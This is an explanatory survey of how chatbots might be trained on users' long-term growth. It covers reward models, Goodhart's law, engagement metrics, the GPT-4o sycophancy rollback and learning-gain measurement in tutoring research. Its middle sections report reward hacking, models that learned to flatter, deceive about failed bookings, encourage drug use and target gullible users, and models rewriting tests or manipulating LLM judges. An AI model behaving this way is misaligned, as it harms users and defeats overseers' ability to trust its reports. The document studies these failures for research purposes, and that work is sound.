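# Training conversational AI on users' long-term growth: what can be measured and what optimization does to the measure

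## What it means to train a chatbot on its users' growth

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Current chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, use large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to predict what comes next. Without further training, a model often continues a question with more text of the same kind instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it again, and much of that later training uses people's judgments about which of two replies is better. People make these judgments when they read the replies, but when someone uses a chatbot to learn algebra, think through a quarrel or change a habit, the result that matters may appear weeks after the conversation.

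User growth means a lasting improvement in a person's skills, beliefs or relationships that remains when the AI is absent. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader concept, "long-horizon outcomes", which covers effects that can appear days or weeks after an interaction. Its examples include more accurate beliefs, which count as growth, and reduced regret, which may not, because someone can regret a decision less without getting better at deciding. In practice, the most important part of the definition of growth is that the improvement remains without the AI. A student who writes a better essay with a chatbot open has shown what the student and the chatbot can do together. Evidence of growth has to come from what a person can do without AI.

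Nobody can observe growth directly, so researchers measure proxies, quantities that stand in for it. A proxy can serve as a research finding, a monitored metric or a training target. A test score is a finding when a researcher gives the test once and reports the result. It is a monitored metric when a company computes it every week and watches for a drop. It becomes a training target when a training process changes the model to increase it.

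OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) combines these uses in one project. In a randomized study of over 300 college students, some prepared for exams with ChatGPT's "study mode", a set of instructions that makes it tutor instead of just answering. Those students scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students who used ordinary online resources, but the two groups' neuroscience scores could not be distinguished. OpenAI then built a suite of automatic graders and standardized tests to follow learners over time, and it wants a way to use the results to improve its models. The announcement doesn't describe any model trained that way. OpenAI still called findings on AI's efficacy for learning "early and mixed" in *A consequential moment for AI and education*, written for the start of the next school year.

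### How preference training works

The best-established way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between replies to the same prompt and fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. Finally, the language model writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

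The reward model gives each reply a single number. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the numbers to people's choices. If reply A scores *a* and reply B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises a reply's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the last step in which the language model writes 16 replies to one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, then makes replies above the average more likely and replies below it less likely.

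The procedure rewards the next reply because raters compare nothing else. Suppose a student asks for help with an equation, and reply A solves it while reply B asks what the student would try first. A rater may well choose A because it is a complete answer, and the reward model then scores replies like A higher. The data don't record whether the student can solve a similar equation next week. A teacher acting as rater might choose B, but then the reward depends on the teacher's prediction of what the student will learn, which can be wrong. Anderson and colleagues point out that such comparisons are cheap to collect and favor whatever feels supportive in the moment, including agreement with the user. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) calls the neglect of later effects "alignment myopia".

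Lambert also describes a newer kind of training that uses verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's work in areas such as mathematics and code. This doesn't solve the problem for a tutor, because the program checks the chatbot's solution and doesn't test the student's ability.

A preference score can become a poor measure even of how good the replies are once a model is trained on it. Baldo and colleagues trained a model to act as a counselor, using a reward model that reflected clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but the model's score on MindEval, an outside benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Meanwhile, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving the outcome it is meant to measure.

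The reward again rose while the MindEval score fell when training used longer conversations, in which the model wrote up to four replies to a patient played by a language model and received the average of their scores. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 new pairs that targeted the known tricks also failed, because the model being trained found different ones. Adding a separate language model that read samples during training and wrote penalties for suspicious patterns did work, and brought the final MindEval score to 3.80. Language models also do the scoring on MindEval, so the experiment shows one proxy diverging from another and does not include patient outcomes.

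### Four demands on a growth measure

A measure that works well in a study can still make a poor training target. A training target must track the outcome, change in ways that can be attributed to the AI, be available soon and often enough to train on, and remain accurate when the AI is optimized for it.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the system's behavior, such as repeatedly endorsing a user's views, from changes in use, such as more frequent requests for advice, and outcomes for the user, such as lower satisfaction with human relationships. For an AI tutor, hours of use and well-structured explanations are weak evidence of learning. A transfer test provides better evidence because students must apply what they learned to problems they weren't directly taught. If they take it a month later without AI, it also checks whether the learning lasts.

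It is hard to tell how much a chatbot contributed to a user's growth because people change for many reasons and choose how much to use it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* discusses a study in which the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes, but heavier voluntary use was associated with worse outcomes. People who were already doing badly may have used the chatbot more, so the association does not show that heavier use caused the harm. Training also requires attributing growth to particular replies. If a student receives 300 replies from a chatbot tutor before an exam, a comparison with other students can estimate the tutor's overall effect, but the algorithm still has to work out which replies to make more likely. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and argue that, as feedback grows sparse and noisy,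 training drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful.

The counseling experiment scored 512 replies in each of 200 steps, or 102,400 in total, which gives an idea of how much signal training usually has. The study of OpenAI's measurement suite in Estonia is very large for education research, covering nearly 20,000 students over several months. One exam per student would yield less than a fifth as many scores as the counseling experiment, and they would all arrive months late.

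Simulation is one way around the delay. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators judged a chatbot's advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. Across three consultancy tasks and experiments with people, training on this hindsight feedback served users better than training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. The timing of a judgment therefore matters even when the judge is the same. But the method depends on the simulation, and *RLHS* predicts that simple simulations will fall short when consequences unfold through many stages.

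A measure used to train a chatbot has to stay accurate while the chatbot is optimized to raise it, a requirement that a research finding never has to meet. Scores on a questionnaire can track learning for years while nobody trains on them, then stop tracking it during one training run.

### Kinds of measure and kinds of study

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) surveys the measures available from psychology and neighboring fields. Most are self-report scales, questionnaires in which people rate their own state. Validated scales exist for loneliness, well-being, personal values, dependence on technology and self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to do something). Many questions in chatbot studies are more about the chatbot than the person. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, asked participants how close they felt to the chatbot, how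 useful it was and whether they would act on its advice. A participant could give the highest rating on every question without having changed.

Behavior logs record what people do. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a six-week study of an exercise-coaching chatbot, used both step counts and participants' ratings of how confident they were that they could follow the chatbot's recommendation for the next seven days. Having both measures helps because confidence can rise while the step count stays flat. However, participants reported their own steps, so the behavioral measure depended partly on how accurately they did so.

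A model can estimate a person's state from what they write, without a questionnaire. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to turn such text-based estimates into rewards or constraints for training. They also warn that poorly validated estimates are weak approximations, and that a user who doesn't mention a state may still be in it. The timing of mentions also matters. Ten mentions of depressive thoughts in one conversation may reflect curiosity, while one mention in each of ten weekly sessions may indicate a growing risk. These weaknesses make text-based estimates easier to justify as a way to alert a human than as a reward.

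| Measure | Example in tutoring | When it arrives | A way to raise it without growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Exam taken without AI | Days to months later | Drill the exact questions |
| Self-report scale | Rating of one's own ability | Minutes to weeks later | Praise the student |
| Behavior log | Exercises completed | Continuously | Set trivial exercises |
| Text-based estimate | Motivation inferred from messages | During the conversation | Prompt the student to use motivated-sounding phrases |

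The conclusions a measure can support also depend on the study's design. A randomized controlled trial assigns chatbots to users at random, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, and a later difference too large for chance to explain is evidence that the chatbot caused it. Researchers often report the difference as a standard deviation (SD) effect, which is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the spread of scores, so that they can compare studies that use different tests. If untutored students average 60 points with an SD of 10 and tutored students average 64, the effect is 0.4 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average tutored student then does better than about 66% of the untutored group. With an effect of 0.8 SD, the average tutored student would do better than about 79%.

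The trials that Mitchell and colleagues describe last three to twelve weeks. Some participants drop out, and those who stay know researchers are logging their conversations, which may change how they behave. Field studies avoid that artificial setting by analyzing conversations people have for their own purposes. They cover far more people and topics, but without random assignment they cannot isolate the chatbot's effect. Private companies also hold most of the data.

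Simulations, which use language models in place of people, are safe and can produce thousands of scores. Over long periods, however, simulated users drift into unrealistic behavior. They can also reproduce stereotypes, and they cannot reveal risks that are missing from their training data. Randomized trials best show whether a chatbot caused a user's growth, but they produce scores the most slowly. Simulations are fast enough for training but involve no real person whose growth could be measured.

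### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its outcome once someone optimizes the proxy. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually happens in language models. Early in training, a high proxy reward correlates with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

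Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they develop from Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017).

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a proxy also selects for its error. Suppose a company tests fifty tutors and keeps the one whose students' test scores rise the most. Part of the winner's lead comes from better teaching and part from luck, or from lessons that happened to match the test, so its students have probably learned less than their scores suggest. This happens with any imperfect proxy. It is also the mildest form of Goodhart's law, since the top-scoring tutor is still the best choice given the scores.

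Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy reaches values far outside the range in which people observed its link to the goal. Among ordinary tutors, those who set more practice problems may teach more. But a tutor trained to maximize completed problems could set hundreds of one-step sums an hour, and nobody could use that relationship to predict what its students learn. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends settling for a high proxy value within the observed range.

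In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Students who know the material finish exercises quickly, so speed predicts knowledge. A tutor that gives students the answers also makes them finish quickly, but they know no more than before. Manheim and Garrabrant give the starker example of a teacher who changes the grades.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. Suppose a school pays a tutoring company according to learning gain, the improvement in students' test scores from before teaching to after. The company can raise its income by rushing students through the first test so that they score low. In AI training, the model itself could be the agent that games the measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies.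 By 2026, the survey by Wang and colleagues listed rewriting tests and manipulating LLM judges (language models that score other models' outputs) among the typical patterns of reward hacking.

### How a measured gain of 0.8 SD becomes 0.4 SD

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. A developer builds many versions of a tutor and measures the gain each one produces. The measured gain M is the sum of true learning G and test coaching Z, a boost on this particular test that leaves nothing useful behind. Assume that G and Z are independent, that each follows a normal distribution around zero across the versions, and that they vary equally. The developer selects a version with a measured gain of 0.8 SD. The formula in Gao and colleagues then reduces to

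expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z)) = 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4 SD.

SD here is the standard deviation of scores among students, and Var is the variance among versions of the tutor. Because learning and coaching vary equally, each accounts on average for half of a high total. If coaching had three times the variance of learning, the expected true gain would be 0.2 SD; if it had a third of the variance, the gain would be 0.6 SD.

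Under these assumptions, more selection still helps. A version with a measured gain of 1.2 SD would have an expected true gain of 0.6 SD. Real optimization can turn out worse. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the ground truth and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized against a smaller model, the score from the large one rose at first and then fell. Regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise cannot produce such a fall, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart.

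El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimizing a measure also depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm, and harm is more likely when the discrepancies are long-tailed. For example, a version of a tutor that had obtained the exam questions could create a large discrepancy between scores and learning, and so outrank every version that teaches well.

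Independence is also doubtful in a classroom, where coaching takes time from teaching. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption. In the tutor example, if learning and coaching are normally distributed and vary equally across versions, the expected true gain stays at 0.4 SD even if versions that coach more teach less. But if coaching has twice the standard deviation of learning, and the correlation between them is −0.75, the version that measures 0.8 SD has an expected true gain of −0.2 SD, which means its students score higher on the test than they would with an average version but are expected to have learned less.

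A developer who sees only the training test cannot tell these cases apart. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests adding a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first, then using one for optimization and the other to estimate the true value. A held-out measure is an outcome measure that developers keep out of training and use only for this check, such as a transfer test for the tutor. A gain of about 0.4 SD on the transfer test, compared with 0.8 SD on the training test, would suggest that about half the measured gain was coaching. If the developer later uses the transfer test to choose between versions, that test comes under the same selection pressure, and the developer needs a new one.

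## Training on approval and engagement

A company could train a chatbot on user growth by asking users how much they had grown and using their answers as the reward. These answers would be a user signal, like a thumbs-up, a heart emoji or the choice to keep chatting. Companies have already trained chatbots on such signals, and the results indicate what training on self-reported growth would do.

User signals are attractive because they come from the people the chatbot serves. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that paid annotators follow written guidelines and may not share everyday users' priorities. User feedback is also plentiful, continuous and free for the company to collect, and it can help adapt a chatbot to each person.

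### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in almost all their tests.

Ordinary preference training compares two replies to the same prompt, but a user who taps thumbs-up has rated only one. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single examples labeled good or bad. In each round, the current model talked with simulated users, and the researchers kept the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings. KTO then made the model more likely to give replies like those in the highest-rated conversations and less likely to give replies like those in the lowest-rated ones.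 The updated model produced the conversations for the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

The experiment had four environments.

| Environment | What simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with advice on how to carry it out |
| Booking assistance | Good news about a booking, when the booking tool had failed out of their sight | Report a booking that did not exist, or talk the user out of booking |
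| Action advice | Conversations after a harmful choice that had turned out to be pleasant | Leave out the risks, so that more users made the choice |
| Political questions | Agreement with their opinions | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

In one therapy conversation, a chef who had promised to stay clean after a heroin overdose asked about taking a small dose before a food critic's visit. The trained model called it a great idea. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued.

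Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and every simulated user in this first experiment gave feedback that the model could game. The results therefore show that training can produce harmful behavior when users reward it, but they don't show how often real users reward it.

### Singling out the users whose feedback can be gamed

Many people would give a therapist-like chatbot a bad rating for recommending heroin. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a short "memory" before each conversation that gave the model clues about the user's character, and with a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognize them and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving normally with everyone else.

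The researchers illustrated this with two versions of the same user, a man who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. When the memory described him as independent, the trained model acknowledged that his anger was doing harm and offered to explore what caused it. When the memory described him as gullible, the model blamed his "weak and incompetent" staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

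In further experiments where half the users were gameable, the model could identify them from arbitrary traits, subtle differences in their first messages, or what they wrote in a second turn, though somewhat less accurately in some of these settings.

Averages hide this kind of harm. If 2% of users were gameable and a model misbehaved with all of them, 98 of every 100 randomly chosen conversations would still look normal. A self-reported growth score would have the same weakness. Some users would give a high score only after real progress, while others would give one to a chatbot that praised them. A chatbot with memory could learn to teach the first group and flatter the second, and its average score would rise in both. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it.

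### How far the repairs worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into every round of training. This reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale and a variant that reused the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but none of the variants was clearly best. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from inventing successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. When a user who wanted a film festival pass worried about reading subtitles, for instance, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film. A user might never notice this kind of nudge,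 though they would eventually discover a false booking.

In the therapy talk and political question environments, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to do harm from the borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the other two environments, the filter failed because the judge often did not recognize the manipulation.

Standard public benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) also gave little warning, because training often left scores unchanged. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data even improved some benchmark scores, although most of the harm in therapy conversations remained.

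Rewarding the model for later ratings may not solve the problem. Williams and colleagues tried optimizing over up to ten steps of a conversation, but training became unstable and harm did not increase much compared with one or two steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. The action-advice environment shows how this could happen, since the model there raised its later ratings by changing what the user did.

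### Love reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues ran their experiment on real users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can attach a heart, or "love" reaction, to a message. Only about one message in a thousand receives one, but the chatbot has enough traffic that the team could collect a million training examples, including 100,000 messages with hearts. They used these to train a reward model that predicts how likely a reply is to receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions among real users.

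The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3, but the love reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random, the version with a love weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more love reactions than the version without the love reward, and the version with a love weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Because love reactions are so rare, the 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra reactions per 100,000 messages.

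The replies became more cheerful, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The most strongly optimized version also began to say goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it answered with a farewell and kept doing so on the following turns. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% without the love reward to 2.0% at the middle weight and 2.8% at the highest. Both optimized versions ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions.

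This is an example of causal Goodhart. People often leave a heart when a good conversation ends, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The model could produce a farewell without a good conversation before it. Its helpfulness score also fell by 4% at the middle weight and 16% at the highest. Han and colleagues recommend keeping the weight low. They saw no repetitive goodbyes in the middle version, but its use of "bye" still nearly tripled, so a lower weight reduced the distortion without removing it.

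### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta also built a chatbot explicitly for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model, which plays characters created by users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight afterwards.

Each new version went through a seven-day A/B test that measured engagement breadth and depth. Breadth was the share of periods in the week when a user was active, averaged over all users. Depth was the average amount of activity among those who used the chatbot at all. Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch improved on the baseline, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

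The model's main reward came from trained annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging, not directly from these measures. The weekly tests showed whether that reward still predicted what users did, and for version 12 it did not. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%, but breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into a region where the reward model was unreliable, an example of extremal Goodhart. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed within that limit and increased engagement again.

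Nie and colleagues also built models to predict hearts, thumbs-ups and whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They judged these models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but rewarded the final answer, so the models favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Training a tutor on the same signal could teach it to stop asking students to try a problem first. The team used two of the predictors only to help rank candidate replies for the model to imitate, which optimizes against the predictors less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

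The weekly tests were a held-out check on the reward model, and they revealed the failure of version 12. They could not check engagement itself in the same way, because a week of activity counts does not show whether users' friendships, skills or beliefs improved.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

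The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Because the changes were made together, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

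OpenAI had evidence against the update before the release. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' ratings. By Sunday, April 27, it saw that the behavior was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

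The A/B test could not catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of signal as the new reward. If users like flattery, they will approve of it in both training and testing. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioral problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. In its first post on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Users would then judge the model after more time had passed, but a satisfied user may still have learned nothing.

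### Approval compared with benefit

Researchers have to measure both approval and harm to find out whether people approve of what harms them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for advice about personal conflicts. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

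In one of two experiments in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic version felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the conflict. They still rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

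Nobody could verify who was right in the participants' own conflicts, so some participants' extra confidence may have been justified. The other experiment used hypothetical conflicts in which people had agreed that the user was in the wrong, and its effects on judgment and repair were larger. Both experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, but a separate study of sycophancy has followed people for several weeks. Ratings and benefit also diverge in education, where students can feel they learned more from a lesson that taught them less.

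*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern outside the laboratory. It used automated classifiers to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for "disempowerment potential". A conversation had this potential if it could distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgments or lead them to act against their values. Severe potential was rare. Anthropic puts it at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Users often asked for this kind of direction, with questions such as "what should I do?", and accepted the answers with little resistance.

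In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users chose to rate, Sharma and colleagues found that, for each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. Still, a developer could use thumbs-down ratings to train the behavior away only if users disliked it, and their ratings did not show that they did.

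Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated up to 32 replies to each and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies optimizes harder for the model's score, but it barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. The preference model was therefore less biased toward such replies than the raw thumbs data would suggest, but it did little to prevent them.

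### From retention to regret

The same problem arose in recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that an online service shows, before it arose in chatbots. Recommender systems learn from clicks, views and likes, and Han and colleagues present their method as a continuation of that tradition. Developers who wanted to look beyond the next click often measured "long-term value" as retention, or whether people keep coming back. Han and colleagues chose love reactions partly because users who gave them were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days after their first day, which the researchers took as evidence of long-term satisfaction.

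Retention takes longer to observe than a click, but it still measures use rather than growth. A student who has mastered algebra has less reason to return to an algebra tutor, so a tutor trained on retention could lose reward by teaching well. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy increased both trust and the intention to return. Han and colleagues name retention, engagement and trust as signals to optimize in future, but Cheng's findings suggest that all three could favor a more sycophantic chatbot.

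A regret survey would instead ask people, some time after a conversation, whether they wished they had acted differently on the chatbot's advice. Sharma and colleagues provide some support for the idea. When a conversation contained signs that a user had acted on a disempowering exchange or adopted its value judgments, the share of thumbs-ups was below average. Some users who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude wrote that they regretted it instantly. But the classifiers often used such expressions of regret to identify these cases, so part of the drop in ratings results from how the researchers selected the cases.

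Regret would also be a risky training target, because a chatbot could lower it by reassuring people that they had been right. It is more useful as a held-out measure, collected from a random sample of users. Even then, it would miss people who don't know anything went wrong. In the study of Claude, users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave more thumbs-ups than average, so a developer would have to check the accuracy of users' beliefs separately.

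## Learning gains in classrooms and tutoring software

Schools test students instead of only asking them how much they have learned. A test measures what a student can do, even if the student misjudges the lesson, so it avoids the main weakness of thumbs-ups and regret surveys. Education researchers have used test scores to measure growth for decades, and in many cases the scores misled them.

A single test measures teaching poorly because some students knew the answers beforehand. Researchers therefore calculate the learning gain from a pre-test and a post-test. Raw gains are hard to compare because a class that starts with an average of 80% can gain at most 20 points, while a class that starts at 30% can gain up to 70.

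Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, used the normalized gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that a class achieves. With class averages in percent, the formula is

g = (post-test − pre-test) / (100 − pre-test).

A class that rises from 40% to 61% gains 21 of 60 possible points, so its normalized gain is 0.35. A class that rises from 80% to 87% also scores 0.35. Hake called a gain of 0.7 or more high and a gain below 0.3 low.

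Hake collected results from 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students, who had taken one of two closely related tests of basic mechanics. In the 14 courses that relied mainly on lectures, the average normalized gain was 0.23. In the other 48, where students worked actively on ideas and got immediate feedback from classmates or instructors, it was 0.48. No course reached 0.7. The normalized gain had almost no correlation with the pre-test score (0.02), whereas the raw gain had a correlation of −0.49, so Hake could use the normalized gain to compare strong and weak classes. But instructors chose whether to send in their results, and Hake acknowledged that this favored outstanding courses. The survey shows that interactive courses can do much better than lectures, but not how much better a typical one does.

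The formula is less reliable for individual students. On a 30-question test, a student who starts with 10 correct answers and gets one more has a normalized gain of 0.05. A student who starts with 28 and gets one more has a gain of 0.5, even if the extra answer was a guess. Rushing the pre-test can also inflates the gain. If the class that finished at 61% had rushed the pre-test and scored 20% instead of 40%, its gain would have been 0.51. These weaknesses matter more when normalized gain is used as a reward, as it has been for some AI tutors that teach simulated students.

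A post-test at the end of a lesson picks up knowledge that students will soon forget. A delayed test, given weeks or months later, measures what remains, and a transfer test guards against memorized answers. Hake could make a limited check on transfer in 30 courses where students also took a separate test of problem solving in mechanics. The courses' average scores on the two post-tests correlated at 0.91. That makes it unlikely that the scores reflected only familiarity with one set of questions, but well-prepared students would have done better on both tests regardless of what the course taught them.

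### How the choice of test changes the result

Intelligent tutoring systems give hints and feedback while a student works through a problem, whereas simpler programs respond only to the final answer. Developers of intelligent tutoring systems long aimed for the 2 SD improvement that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom attributed to human tutoring in 1984. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, point out that Bloom's tutored students also followed a mastery program, in which students must master one topic before starting the next. That program raised scores by 1.2 SD without tutors. VanLehn's 2011 review, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, put the effect of human tutoring at 0.79 SD and that of software that responded to each step of a solution at 0.76 SD, so the software seemed to teach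 about as well as a person.

Kulik and Fletcher combined 50 controlled evaluations of these systems and found a median effect of 0.66 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 75th percentile. The type of test affected the result more than any other feature they examined. The average effect was 0.73 SD in the 38 evaluations that used local tests (written by researchers, developers or teachers for a particular program) and 0.13 SD in the nine that used standardized tests.

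These evaluations also differed in other ways. Most of the standardized results came from large studies of one product, Cognitive Tutor, in American school mathematics, while many local results came from small studies in colleges. Studies that gave both kinds of test to the same students provide better evidence. Kulik and Fletcher report three such studies, as well as reviews that found the same pattern for other teaching methods.

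| Evidence | Effect on local tests | Effect on standardized tests or questions |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Cognitive Tutor, 1997 study | 0.99 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Cognitive Tutor, grade 7 | 0.71 SD | 0.18 SD |
| Cognitive Tutor, grade 8 | 0.28 SD | 0.13 SD |
| Review of reciprocal teaching, a method for reading comprehension | 0.88 SD | 0.32 SD |
| Review of mastery learning | 0.57 SD | 0.29 SD |

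The gap partly reflects test alignment, or how well a test covers what a course set out to teach. The early version of Cognitive Tutor taught students to solve algebra problems, and the local tests measured that skill. The standardized tests were multiple-choice and put less weight on problem solving. Kulik and Fletcher conclude that the software taught its intended skills without harming other skills, and they recommend using both kinds of test.

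A less favorable explanation is that students may do well on a developer's test because they know the format. Kulik and Fletcher excluded evaluations whose tests reused questions from the lessons, but a developer can still write new questions that closely resemble the software's exercises. Two test scores aren't enough to determine how much of the difference between 0.99 and 0.36 SD comes from this familiarity and how much from real skills that the standardized test missed.

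A better test would cover what the teaching is meant to achieve but be written by someone outside the project. Evaluations of the DARPA Digital Tutor, which trained US Navy information technicians, came closer. Third parties prepared a four-hour written test and a half-hour oral examination, and in one evaluation teams of trainees also handled real requests for technical help. In that evaluation, trainees who had spent 16 weeks with the tutor outperformed trainees from a 35-week classroom course by an average of 3.18 SD. But the comparison involved only 24 people, and Fletcher was an author of both the evaluation and the meta-analysis.

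Even with a good test, gains that come from a teacher's work can be mistaken for effects of the software. In one geometry study that Kulik and Fletcher describe, the software raised scores by 0.96 SD in the classes of a teacher who had experience using it. In the classes of two teachers who were new to it, the effect was −0.23 SD. The experienced teacher walked around the room helping students and setting extra questions, while the other two graded papers.

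### The RAND trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra

The research organization RAND tested Cognitive Tutor on a much larger scale, and Pane, Griffin and colleagues reported the results in 2014. According to *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018), the trial covered 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states, with nearly 18,700 high school students and 6,800 middle school students. The researchers matched similar schools and randomly assigned them to keep their existing algebra course or adopt Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, which combined a textbook with software. Each school took part for two years, with a different group of students in the second year.

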